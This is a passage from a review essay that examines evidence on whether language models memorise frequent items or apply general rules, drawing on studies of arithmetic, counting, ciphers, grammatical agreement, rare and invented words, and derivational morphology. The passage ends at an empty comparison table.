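This helps to explain why the gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years after eight solved examples. Accuracy was 99.6%, so the gap could not have exceeded 4 points whatever method the model used. The result with four examples is more informative, because accuracy was 96.7% and the gap could have been as large as 33 points. It was 2.9, so the remaining errors did not fall mainly on the rarest numbers. With so few questions at each end of the frequency range, this is only weak evidence that GPT-J had found the rule of adding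 a zero.

Low accuracy limits how large the gap can be. A model that gets 2% of the questions right cannot have a gap above 20 points, even if all its correct answers involve the most common numbers. The GPT-Neo models did much worse at arithmetic than GPT-J. Razeghi and colleagues report that these models relied on the training data "to a much lower extent", but this does not show that small models depend less on frequency, because their low accuracy restricts the gap.

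When accuracy is near zero, the share of correct answers that come from the most frequent tenth of numbers is a better measure than the gap. With two examples of multiplication with "#", GPT-J's gap was 14.1 points. Its accuracy on the most frequent tenth was therefore at least 14.1%, which means that tenth accounted for at least 45% of all correct answers. For plain multiplication, where the gap was 77.6 points, that share was between 22% and 28%. By this measure, correct answers were more concentrated on common numbers in the task with the smaller gap. Razeghi and colleagues also found that the smaller models could solve only the questions with frequent numbers.

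### Small, round and common numbers

Razeghi and colleagues recommend experiments that intervene in training, because they may not have ruled out every other difference between common and rare numbers that could produce the accuracy gaps.

The most obvious confounder is the size of the numbers. The ten most frequent numbers below 100 are probably mostly single digits, with a few round numbers such as 10 and 20. Long multiplication of 7 × 38 requires two single-digit products, while 67 × 38 requires four, as well as more additions. A zero at the end of a number also saves steps. A model with a general but error-prone method would therefore do better on the common numbers even if its corpus contained every number equally often.

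The researchers' results for addition help to exclude another explanation, that GPT-J often mistook the rarest numbers for others, as a noisy rule learner might. Those mistakes would make its sums wrong as well as its products, because both tasks use the same first numbers and so have the same ten rarest. With two examples, GPT-J averaged 88.2% on addition, with a gap of 16.8 points. If it scored at least its average on the most common numbers, it scored between 71% and 83% on the rarest. On multiplication, it scored at most 22.4% with the same rare numbers.

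Misidentified numbers therefore can't explain most of the multiplication gap, unless multiplication needs a more exact representation of a number than addition does. The test items also make this explanation less likely, because Razeghi and colleagues chose only very frequent terms, expecting the models to represent them reliably. Either the rarer numbers are harder to multiply, or GPT-J has stored fewer of their products.

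Comparing neighbouring numbers, which are almost the same size, would help to separate these possibilities. GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and on 24, averaged over the second operand, differed by more than 20 points. But this is a single pair that Razeghi and colleagues chose to illustrate the effect, so it is weak evidence.

### Common answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) systematically compared neighbouring numbers in a counting task instead of multiplication. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of up to 100 letters or words and asked how many there were. Neither model belongs with the small models discussed so far, though OpenAI has not published their sizes. OpenAI has not released their training text either, so McCoy and colleagues took the numbers' frequencies from C4, a public collection of web pages.

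One test compared the models' accuracy at counting letters in lists whose lengths were common numbers with their accuracy on lists of neighbouring lengths. Common numbers were those at least twice as frequent as the numbers one or two away. The two sets of lists had the same average length. Round numbers are also no easier to count to, since counting 30 letters takes no fewer steps than counting 29. Both models were much more accurate when the correct count was a common number.

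Over lengths from 1 to 100, the rank correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the correct number was 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model and whether it counted letters or words. The correlation between accuracy and the size of the number was 0.57 to 0.81. In a regression with both factors, frequency had a significant effect in all four cases, but size had a significant effect only when the models counted letters.

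This is better evidence than the multiplication gap that frequency itself matters, but it does not show that the models recalled stored answers, since they can hardly have stored the lengths of all these lists. McCoy and colleagues give the Bayesian explanation that the previous section applied to rare verb forms, in which a model leans towards the more common number when the count is uncertain. In one example, GPT-4 answered 30 for lists of both 30 and 29 letters. A large frequency effect can therefore come from a rough general ability combined with a bias towards common answers.

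They tested this preference directly with rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely word of similar spelling, and asked the models to decode the altered sentences from rot-13. For example, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it". Both models gave the likely original word more often than the unlikely replacement, which was the correct answer. A failure to decode the word would not by itself explain this particular error.

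GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was a scrambled string of unlikely words. In the same comparison, its accuracy at putting reversed sentences back in order fell from 97% to 53%. The probability of the input had much less effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of scrambled ones, and the input's probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversing sentences, translating them into Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

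McCoy and colleagues had predicted this difference. They expected that a rare input should reduce accuracy only when the model needs information it learns mostly from examples of that input, while a common answer has an advantage whenever the model's prediction is uncertain. They suggest that where input frequency does matter, the model has partly memorised individual cases, such as the rot-13 versions of particular words, and has not fully learned the rule.

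They count Razeghi and colleagues' results as a case where input frequency has a large effect, which on their view would mean that GPT-J's multiplication involves some memorisation. But the first number in a multiplication also affects how common the answer is, since small and round numbers tend to have more common products. Ranking problems by the frequency of the first number therefore mixes the effect of input frequency with the effect of answer frequency.

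### A reasoning model at the ceiling

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually had to answer these questions without writing out intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. Like the earlier models, it is a large commercial model of unpublished size. It did better overall, but its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

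The follow-up also compared common and rare versions of the same task, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words or from their second letters. The earlier models had done much better on at least some of the common versions, but o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every task (100% and 99.9% for acronyms), so task frequency no longer seemed to affect accuracy.

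McCoy and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect, so they made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1-preview was again substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better at a 13-place cipher than at a rarer 12-place one, but only when the decoded sentence was not highly likely.

They also counted the tokens that o1-preview produced while working towards its answers. It used far more on the rare kind of acronym, even though it got nearly all of both kinds right. This is like measuring response times in the past-tense experiments, where people's accuracy alone would have shown little. Token use was almost the same for both versions in three of the five pairs of tasks, but the acronym result shows that frequency can affect how many tokens a model uses even when accuracy is flat.

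### Facts that no rule yields

Nobody can work out a person's birth date from their name, so a model whose training data didn't include the date can only guess, and its guess will almost always be wrong. For questions like this, we should expect accuracy to depend on how often the fact appears in the training corpus.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the birth dates of public figures, whom they divided into four groups by how often their names occur in C4. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the people in the most frequent group and 23% in the least frequent. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99% and 9%. All the dates are on Wikipedia, so these models can fail to recall a fact even when it is available on the web.

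The rise from 23% to 99% is similar to GPT-J's rise from at most 22% to at least 78% on multiplication. This similarity doesn't show that GPT-J looked up its products in the same way, because the models, corpora and frequency ranges differ. If researchers tested facts and products in the same model, over the same range of frequencies, the facts could serve as the control recommended in the previous section.

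In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) used both kinds of task, though with tiny networks and without varying frequency. They trained character-level transformers on all sums and differences of two single digits, except the four questions that combine 5 and 7. They trained the same designs separately on the capitals of 50 places. The smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters in the arithmetic task, answered all four missing questions correctly in ten attempts at each, but recalled only 8% of the capitals. Three larger networks, with about 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, recalled every capital and answered every arithmetic question from training, but got none of the missing ones right.

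The arithmetic questions in training all occurred about equally often. Every network answered them all correctly, so comparing accuracy with counts could not have revealed the difference between the networks. The four questions missing from training did reveal it, but four questions are a very small test. The smallest network also got none of the additions right when Barron and White extended the range to 19, so they do not claim that it learned a general procedure for addition.

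### Distributional memorisation

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) instead used the probabilities a model gives to correct answers. They define distributional memorisation as these probabilities following frequencies in the training corpus. They tested Pythia models with about 14 million to 12 billion parameters against the Pile, and used OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for some of the work.

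They computed it as follows:

- They took short phrases from a task's questions and answers, and paired each question phrase with answer phrases of similar meaning, as judged by a separate language model.
- They counted the documents in the corpus that contain both phrases of a pair, and divided this by the count for the question phrase alone. The result estimates how likely the answer phrase is, given the question phrase.
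- They gave the tested model the question and the correct answer, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of the answer phrase.
- They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities, over all the pairs in the test. It is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

To take an invented example, suppose "capital of Peru" occurs in 10,000 documents and "Lima" occurs in 4,000 of those. The estimate from the corpus is then 0.4. If the model gives high probabilities to answers that often occur with their question phrases and low probabilities to answers that seldom do, the correlation will be high.

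Wang and colleagues also tried a version that takes the longest stretch of text just before each token, provided that stretch occurs somewhere in the corpus, and counts which tokens follow it there. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses this version. This method measures how closely a model follows local word sequences, so it misses associations between phrases far apart in a document.

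The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, a trivia question set. It was above 0.35 with three-word phrases, and it rose with model size, as accuracy did. A correlation of 0.35 means that the corpus estimates account for only about an eighth of the variation in the model's ranking, since 0.35² is about 0.12. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the correlation was above 0.25 for subjects that mainly need knowledge and generally weaker for those that need reasoning. It fell with model size in both groups. The correlation was not significant on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

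They conclude that models rely on memorisation for facts and on generalisation for reasoning. The conclusion about facts is plausible, but the one about reasoning depends heavily on how they define generalisation. They treat it as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so any fall in the correlation counts as more generalisation. A model that assigned probabilities at random would then appear to generalise very well. The Pythia models got fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems right, so there may be no correlation there only because they couldn't solve the problems.

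Translation quality was higher for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, although the model's probabilities did not follow the counts for individual pairs. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the corpus. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger amount of relevant text improved a general skill. If so, accuracy can rise with frequency without the model memorising more of the answers. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only six languages, and a new phrase pair may be a mistranslation.

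Wang and colleagues' results also include a confounder much like number size. Pythia models below 410 million parameters scored under 10% on MMLU questions with about 150 matching phrase pairs, though guessing would give 25%. Wang and colleagues found more mathematics and reasoning problems among these questions, so the groups with different counts also contained different kinds of questions.

Two further experiments go beyond correlation. In one, the team estimated how much each training document had helped the model with a test question by comparing the parameter changes that the document and the question would each cause at several points in training. Documents containing both phrases of a pair helped more than documents containing only the answer phrase, and their influence was greatest for TriviaQA. This suggests that for facts, co-occurrence matters more than the frequency of the answer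 alone. The method approximates the effect of removing a document and retraining, and the researchers sampled only 50 documents per question.

In the other experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in the prompt to use phrases that were more common or less common in the corpus. On TriviaQA, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia scored 17% with the more common phrases and 9% with the less common ones. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions scored 23.5% and 23.2% respectively, so the benefit was not consistent. On GSM8K, the ordinary model scored 2.6% with the more common phrases and 2.8% with the less common ones, a difference too small to support the claim that unfamiliar wording helps with reasoning.

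### What counts can establish

A large gap in accuracy between common and less common numbers is enough to show that an average score is misleading, whatever the cause. Someone who relied on GPT-J for multiplication in 2022 would have needed to know that it failed on most products of the less common numbers. The gap is also evidence against the claim that the model multiplies all numbers equally well.

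The reason for the gap is much harder to establish from counts. In these studies, the common items were often also smaller numbers, easier questions or more probable answers. Researchers can match items on the differences they know about, as McCoy and colleagues did for number size, but they may overlook others. Even a well-matched comparison may not show whether the model has stored more answers about common items or has learned to handle them better.

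To narrow this down, researchers could compare multiplication questions that differ in how often the two numbers and the answer occur together, but match in how often each occurs separately and in how many steps the calculation takes. If accuracy still rose with the combined count, the most likely explanation would be that the model had stored the products. Razeghi and colleagues' three gaps do not provide this comparison, because each ranking lets the other counts vary.

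If accuracy did not vary with the count in such a comparison, that would be weaker evidence against memorisation, because the training corpus might contain the products in forms that the count missed, such as a table whose row and column headings are more than five words from the answer.

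## Grammar tests with frequent, rare and invented words

Grammar tests avoid some of the confounders that make arithmetic results hard to interpret. Multiplying by 67 takes more steps than multiplying by 7, but making a verb agree with a rare noun takes no more steps than making it agree with a common one. Researchers can also put both nouns in the same sentence frame, so that almost nothing else changes. In most of these tests, accuracy varies much less with word frequency than GPT-J's accuracy in multiplication did, and one study found an almost flat plot of accuracy against frequency, as the argument from token frequency requires.

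### Sentence probability and grammatical preference

A language model gives a low probability to any sentence with a rare word, so probability alone is a poor guide to whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property, such as "The horse walks" and "The horse walk". They count the model as correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The difference between the two log probabilities, called the margin, shows how strong the preference is.

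In an invented example, a model gives "The horse walks" a log probability of −20 and "The horse walk" −24. Replacing "horse" with "gelding" lowers these to −27 and −31. The acceptable sentence is now about 1,100 times less likely, but it is still about 55 times more likely than the unacceptable one, as it was with "horse".

The rare noun's own probability doesn't affect the comparison because a left-to-right model's log probability for a sentence is the sum of each token's log probability given the text before it. Both sentences begin with "The gelding", so the terms for those words are equal, and only the terms from the verb onwards can differ.

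The frequency of the verb form does not cancel. "Walk" is more common than "walks", and a model might favour it after any noun. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, dealt with this by scoring four sentences together:

score = ½ [log P(The horse walks) − log P(The horse walk) + log P(The horses walk) − log P(The horses walks)]

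If the model adds a fixed bonus to "walk" wherever it occurs, the formula subtracts the bonus once and adds it once, so it cancels out. Always choosing the more common verb form would therefore not improve a model's result.

### Noun frequency and agreement

Yu and colleagues used ten kinds of sentence. Six test whether the verb agrees with its subject, sometimes with another noun in between, as in "The cat next to the boys jumps". The other four test whether a reflexive pronoun agrees with the right noun, as in "The lawyers said the defendant incriminated himself", where "himself" has to match the defendant and not the lawyers. For each noun and each kind of sentence, the researchers filled the remaining slots at random 500 times and averaged the scores.

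The researchers tested BERT (110 million parameters), Transformer-XL (about 260 million) and the largest GPT-2 (1.56 billion) on between 704 and 916 nouns for people and other animate beings. They counted how often each noun appeared in Transformer-XL's 103-million-token training corpus and in a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus. For BERT, they had to use Transformer-XL's corpus as a stand-in.

Noun frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.03. The frequencies covered more than four orders of magnitude, and nouns that occurred about 100 times scored no lower as a group than those that occurred about a million times.

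This flat result is more convincing than most. The scores are margins, so a ceiling at 100% accuracy can't have masked an effect. Some nouns also did consistently better than others, so the scores are not just noise. Nouns that scored high on one kind of sentence tended to score high on others, and nouns' scores had a significant positive correlation in 24 of 30 comparisons between two models on the same kind of sentence.

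An item-specific learner would also have had trouble with the rare nouns. The researchers combined each noun with verbs from a list of 228 to 615, depending on the model. A noun that occurs 100 times can have been the subject of at most about 100 different verbs, and in practice far fewer, so most of its test sentences pair it with a verb it never occurred with in training. This argument is strongest for Transformer-XL because the researchers counted words directly in its corpus. That model also reads whole words, so it could not have inferred a noun's number from a separate "-s" token.

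However, 100 occurrences may already be plenty, as they were for verb forms in Wei, Garrette and colleagues' BERT models. Yu and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about nouns that occur five times.

The consistent differences between nouns are harder to explain. Training should reduce them, since the model has many chances to learn a common noun's number. Yu and colleagues considered whether the models learn a noun's number and later forget it, but rejected this because forgetting should affect rare nouns more, as more text separates their occurrences. They do not settle on a cause. The models do not treat all nouns alike, as they would if they applied a rule that ignores content, and a test of frequency alone would not have shown this.

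### Five sentences about a wug

If models handle a noun's grammar as well after 100 occurrences as after a million, a handful might be enough. To test this, Yu and colleagues added an invented word to the vocabularies of BERT and GPT-2, either "wug" as a singular noun or "wuz" as a plural one. They fine-tuned each model on five sentences containing the word, all of a single type, then ran the ten tests.

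After five sentences like "The wug is tall", both models did about as well with the new noun as with real ones. Five sentences with a reflexive pronoun ("The wug hurt himself") worked about as well overall and helped most on the tests of reflexives. Five sentences with an ordinary verb ("The wug walks") helped less. The models had the most difficulty when a relative clause separated the noun from its verb.

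The researchers also tried sentences that show the noun's number only through their meaning. "The wug worked all alone" suggests a single wug, but the verb would be the same for several wugs. Training on such sentences improved the models' choice between "himself" and "themselves", but no singular construction of this kind gave consistently correct results in both models.

These results are better evidence of generalisation than the flat plot. A model that has seen "wug" only in "The wug is tall" has no examples of it with "jumps" or "himself", so it could not choose these forms by memorising which words appear with "wug". It must have already learned to connect "is" with other signs of a singular noun. However, fine-tuning presents the five sentences together at the very end of training, when the model has already learned the rest of English. Five occurrences scattered through a large corpus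 might have much less effect.

### Rare words in 67 kinds of sentence

Agreement is only a small part of grammar. White and Arase started from BLiMP, a standard set of minimal pairs that covers 67 kinds of sentence, and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each kind of sentence, they generated 1,000 pairs in each of the three frequency bands described in the first section, which range from common words like "daughter" to rare ones like "bhikkhuni". They tested seven base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models have about 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, so most are well above the usual range for small models.

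The acceptable sentences became steadily less likely as their words became rarer. From the most to the least frequent words, the log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, which makes each word about 13 times less probable. The total for a typical eight-word sentence fell by about 20. The average margin between acceptable and unacceptable sentences changed little, from 2.70 in the common band to 2.62 in the rarest. Accuracy fell by between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5 7B, from 78.1% to 77.5%) and 2.6 points (Gemma 4 31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%).

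The average change is small, but it combines large increases and large decreases. The table gives the change in accuracy from the common band to the rarest, in percentage points. The "Yes/No" column comes from a different method, in which the researchers asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". This column leaves out the smallest model, which did little better than chance on such questions.

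| Kind of sentence | Example from a rare band | Sentence probability | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman | −14.7 | −15.1 |
| Missing object | Shysters thieve / chasten | −2.7 | −14.4 |
| Gender of a reflexive | Every opa isn't slicing himself / itself | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Determiner and noun | The jockeys antagonize this / these reformist | +0.7 | +0.4 |
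| Subject and verb, all types | This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has / have whopped some galangals | +2.5 | +2.4 |

The largest losses are on sentences that require knowledge of a particular word. The forms of "lug" and "loll" don't show that only "lug" takes an object, so the model must have learned this from sentences containing those verbs. Similarly, it has to know that an "opa" is a grandfather. In the agreement sentences, the "-s" on "zombis" and words such as "this" show which nouns are singular or plural, so a model that has never seen the word "gamine" can still choose the right verb.

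Rare words even helped with agreement. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead a model. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" can lead the model to prefer "have" to the correct "has". Replacing "sergeants" with a rare noun makes this error less likely, because "zombis have" is much less familiar. If this is right, the models use stored word sequences as well as grammatical cues, and they are more accurate when those sequences are unavailable.

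The drop of 0.6 to 2.6 points also depends on the scoring method. With Yes/No questions, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.5 points in the six models that could use the method. The missing-object sentences show why the results differ. When scored by sentence probability, the models get only about two thirds of the pairs with common words right, which leaves less room for rare words to lower the score. With Yes/No questions, the six models average 87% on pairs with common words and 73% on pairs with rare ones.

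Differences in word frequency within a band may partly explain the low starting point. "Thieve" and "chasten" are different words, so their own probabilities do not cancel in the comparison. Even in the rarest band, one word can be ten times as frequent as another, which could shift the log probability by 2.3, nearly as much as the average margin.

Tokenisation doesn't explain the overall decline. Sentences average 9.7 tokens in the common band and 14.0 in the rarest, but when the researchers compared only common and rare pairs with about the same number of tokens, the average decline increased from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

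Unclear test sentences explain some of the models' decline on rarer words. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the kinds of sentence where the models declined most clearly, the speakers chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions in the common band and 87.7% in the rarest. They could not decide on 16% of the pairs in the common band and 33% in the rarest, where the most frequent reason was that they did not know a word. With Yes/No questions, the models declined by 6.7 points on these kinds of sentence, and by 4.2 points after the researchers removed pairs that at least two speakers had not judged as intended.

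A frequency effect does not show that a speaker lacks a rule of grammar. These three people show the effect even though they know how the passive works. What they don't know is whether "flounce" takes an object, and a noisy rule learner is in the same position.

The most serious limitation is that White and Arase took their word counts from an outside list, not from the models' training data, where even the rarest words probably appeared very often. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words. If the words in the rarest band are as common in that data as in English generally, each occurs well over 100,000 times. The flat result on agreement may therefore come from comparing words that were common in training with words that were even more common.

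The researchers also looked up pairs of neighbouring content words, such as a verb and its object, in a corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 18% in the common band to 86% in the rarest, while accuracy fell only by the small amount already described. This suggests that the models don't rely on records of particular word pairs. But the same caution applies here, because the corpus has about a billion words and pairs missing from it could still occur many times in the models' training text.

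### Words that occur once in the corpus

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, avoided this uncertainty by testing models whose training corpora they could count. The models come from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language that a child hears. The researchers tested eight designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The models had about 125 to 150 million parameters. The researchers sorted nouns and verbs by exactly how many times they occurred in the corpus, from more than 512 times down to once. For tests of word forms, they also included forms that never occurred, such as the plural of a noun that appeared only in the singular.

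A large language model wrote the test sentences, and the researchers swapped words between them to make incorrect ones. In the test of meaning, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". Another test swaps forms of one word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and a third tests agreement in sentences such as "The strategist analyzes". As in Yu and colleagues' formula, the correct and incorrect sentences being compared contain the same words overall, so a preference for a common word cancels out.

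Accuracy fell sharply from the most to the least frequent words:

| Test | Models trained on 10 million words | Models trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | −31.9 points | −29.1 points |
| Word form | −19.9 points | −17.5 points |
| Agreement | −12.6 points | −7.9 points |

Even so, the models' accuracy on words that occurred once stayed significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model may learn something useful from a single occurrence, or that it may infer a rare word's meaning from the pieces the tokeniser splits it into.

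To examine how splitting words into pieces affects the results, the researchers trained more models of one 125-million-parameter design with different tokenisers. Models that read single letters did best on word forms and agreement, where rarity affected them only mildly, probably because they could recognise endings such as "-ed" and "-s" even on rare words. They still did much worse on the meaning of rare words. A model that read only whole words fell to chance on the meaning of words that occurred once in the 100-million-word corpus, but not on those that occurred once in the smaller corpus. The researchers suspect it forgot them because the larger corpus left less capacity for each word.

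A word that occurred, say, eight times in the corpus gave a model more trouble if the corpus had 10 million words than if it had 100 million. A model that learned each word separately should do about equally well in both cases, because it has the same number of examples of the word. A model with a general skill could use those examples better after more practice with the rest of English. The result is therefore some evidence of a general skill, but the two tests used different words, and the models trained on more text also knew the other words in each sentence better.

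At first sight these results contradict the flat plots. The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Model size | Rarest words | Effect of rarity on agreement | Effect on knowledge of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 110M to 1.56B | About 100 occurrences | None | Not tested |
| White and Arase | About 4B to 72B | Zipf 1.2, perhaps over 100,000 occurrences | Accuracy rises by 2.5 points | Accuracy on passives falls by about 15 points |
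| Algayres and colleagues | About 125M to 150M | 1 occurrence, or none for some word forms | Accuracy falls by 8 to 13 points | Accuracy falls by 29 to 32 points |

Much of the contrast comes from differences between the tasks. Over a third of the average fall in LongTail-Swap comes from a test of word meaning, which can't be passed with knowledge of grammar alone. In both studies that tested this, rare words lower scores most on tasks that require knowing the word itself and least on tasks that require making words agree grammatically.

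On agreement tests, the models in LongTail-Swap still lose accuracy on rare words, while the larger models do not. The larger models have up to 500 times as many parameters, but they also trained on much more text, so even their rarest words appeared far more often in training. These studies can't show whether model size or the number of occurrences explains the difference. Yu and colleagues' results favour the number of occurrences, because their BERT is no larger than the BabyLM models and showed no effect of frequency on agreement.

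The measured effect of frequency also depends on the scoring method. When Algayres and colleagues compared ordinary pairs of sentences instead of scoring four together, using the same models and test words, the average correlation between frequency and accuracy on agreement fell from 0.90 to −0.18 for the models trained on 10 million words. White and Arase used ordinary pairs, so their method may also have hidden an effect in sentences where the contrasting word is itself a rare verb.

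### Words that pretraining should not have supplied

An invented word has a frequency of zero, so it should be a clean test of whether a model can apply what it has learned to something new. With real words, it is hard to be sure that a use is new to a model trained on much of the web.

*COGS* (2020), a benchmark by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, requires a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Most of its test types put a word in a role that it did not have in the benchmark's training set. For example, "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. This use is new to a network trained only on the benchmark, but a pretrained model's earlier training data probably included many sentences in which somebody sees or feeds a hedgehog.

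In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) removed this advantage by replacing the controlled words. One version of the test used new strings of letters, and the other used new tokens whose rows in the model's embedding table were untrained. T5, a Google model that comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, did worse in both versions, so its earlier scores had probably overstated its ability to combine known parts in new ways.

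*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) provides evidence that the new words are not harder to process in themselves. Pretrained models again did much worse when the researchers replaced the words, but models without pretraining, which had no earlier exposure to either set of words, did not.

The drop shows that familiarity with individual words contributed to the scores, but not that the models lacked a general procedure. A noisy rule learner would also do worse on new tokens, because each one starts with an arbitrary row of numbers. A model that can't recognise a token as a noun will have trouble placing it correctly in a formula, even if it has learned how subjects and objects work.

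Another result from *COGS* supports this reading. Raising the number of training examples for each controlled word from one to 100 improved all three models, but only on tests that put a known word in a new role. The models did not improve on tests of new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting.

### Rules and analogies

An invented word can also show which kind of general procedure a model uses. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J (6 billion parameters) chooses between "-ity" and "-ness" when turning English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability), and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" but "manipulativeness".

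The researchers invented adjectives such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", 50 for each of the four endings, and checked that neither these adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler models they had fitted to real words in the same corpus.

One of these models learns rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the one in which it has most confidence. The other works by analogy. It keeps every example and lets the stored words vote, with more weight for words that resemble the new one. In outline, its support for "-ness" after a new adjective x is

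support(-ness) = Σ nⱼ × similarity(x, j)

where j runs over the stored adjectives that take "-ness". In a version based on types, every word has one vote, so nⱼ is 1. In a version based on tokens, nⱼ is the number of times the noun occurs in the corpus, so a common noun can outvote many rare ones. The rule model also has both versions.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
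|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The figures show how often each model agreed with GPT-J. Rules and analogies lead to the same answers on the regular endings, so success there can't show which of them GPT-J uses. The same problem affects subject-verb agreement, the source of most of the evidence for rules.

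Analogy based on tokens matches GPT-J best on the variable endings. Among real adjectives that end in "-lative", 88 have nouns in "-ity" and only 27 have nouns in "-ness". Both rule models and analogy based on types accordingly predict "-ity" for the invented adjective "pepulative". But analogy based on tokens predicts "-ness", because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also predicts "-ness".

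Token frequency therefore appears to affect even invented words, through the similar words that a model has stored. A plot of accuracy against each test word's own frequency could not show this, since every invented word has a frequency of zero. Hofmann and colleagues contrast the models with people, who generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern and give little extra weight to the most common ones.

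GPT-J's choices for real words suggest that it has stored many of these words. Across 48,995 adjectives, it chose the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time on average. For adjectives in "-ive", where the ending does not reliably predict the noun, it still chose the more common one 84% of the time. Even for words with regular endings, its behaviour depended on how frequent each word was.

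Hofmann and colleagues go too far in concluding that their findings refute the idea that GPT-J uses rules for this task. Predictions from token-based analogy differ from GPT-J's choices in about three in ten cases on the variable endings, and for "-ive" the advantage of token-based analogy over token-based rules is not statistically significant. The frequency effect on regular words shows that GPT-J has stored them, but a speaker can store a form and also have a rule for producing it, as Alegre and Gordon argued about "jumped". The study does establish that a system can handle new words sensibly by comparing them with stored ones, so success on invented words does not prove that a system uses a rule.

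### Languages described in a prompt

The invented adjectives in the GPT-J test resembled existing words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for tasks in which resemblance to training text would help little or would lead to the wrong answer. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers described invented languages in ordinary English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers from each model for each set of rules. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

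In one test, the prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the researchers asked for a story in a language built from these pairs, the pairs made up 57% to 71% of all letter pairs in three models' typical answers. When the prompt kept the list but asked for an ordinary English story, the share was about 2% or less, so the list alone did not produce the effect. Llama did not reliably distinguish the two requests, and even a model that does could succeed largely by copying from the list.

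The translation tests are more demanding. They combine 15 or more rules about vocabulary, tense, word order and metaphor, and have fixed correct answers. When the language used ordinary letters, all the models' answers were closer to the correct ones than random strings were. In a second language, where the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced an exact match.

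The exact matches are hard to attribute to memorised text, especially since the researchers searched eight large corpora for passages from their prompts and answers and found nothing relevant. But the models were given these rules in the prompt, while the dispute over small models is about what they learn from training examples. The study also did not vary word frequency. It shows that at least one large model can sometimes apply rules to symbols it has rarely encountered in those roles, and that most of the tested models do this badly.

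### What each kind of learner predicts

An ideal rule learner makes no errors, so it can't explain the results of any of these studies. It remains unclear how well the results fit an item-specific learner, a noisy rule learner, or a learner that works by analogy, as in Hofmann and colleagues' account of GPT-J. An analogical learner stores examples, as an item-specific learner does, but can extend them to new words.

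| Result | Item-specific learner | Noisy rule learner | Learner by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
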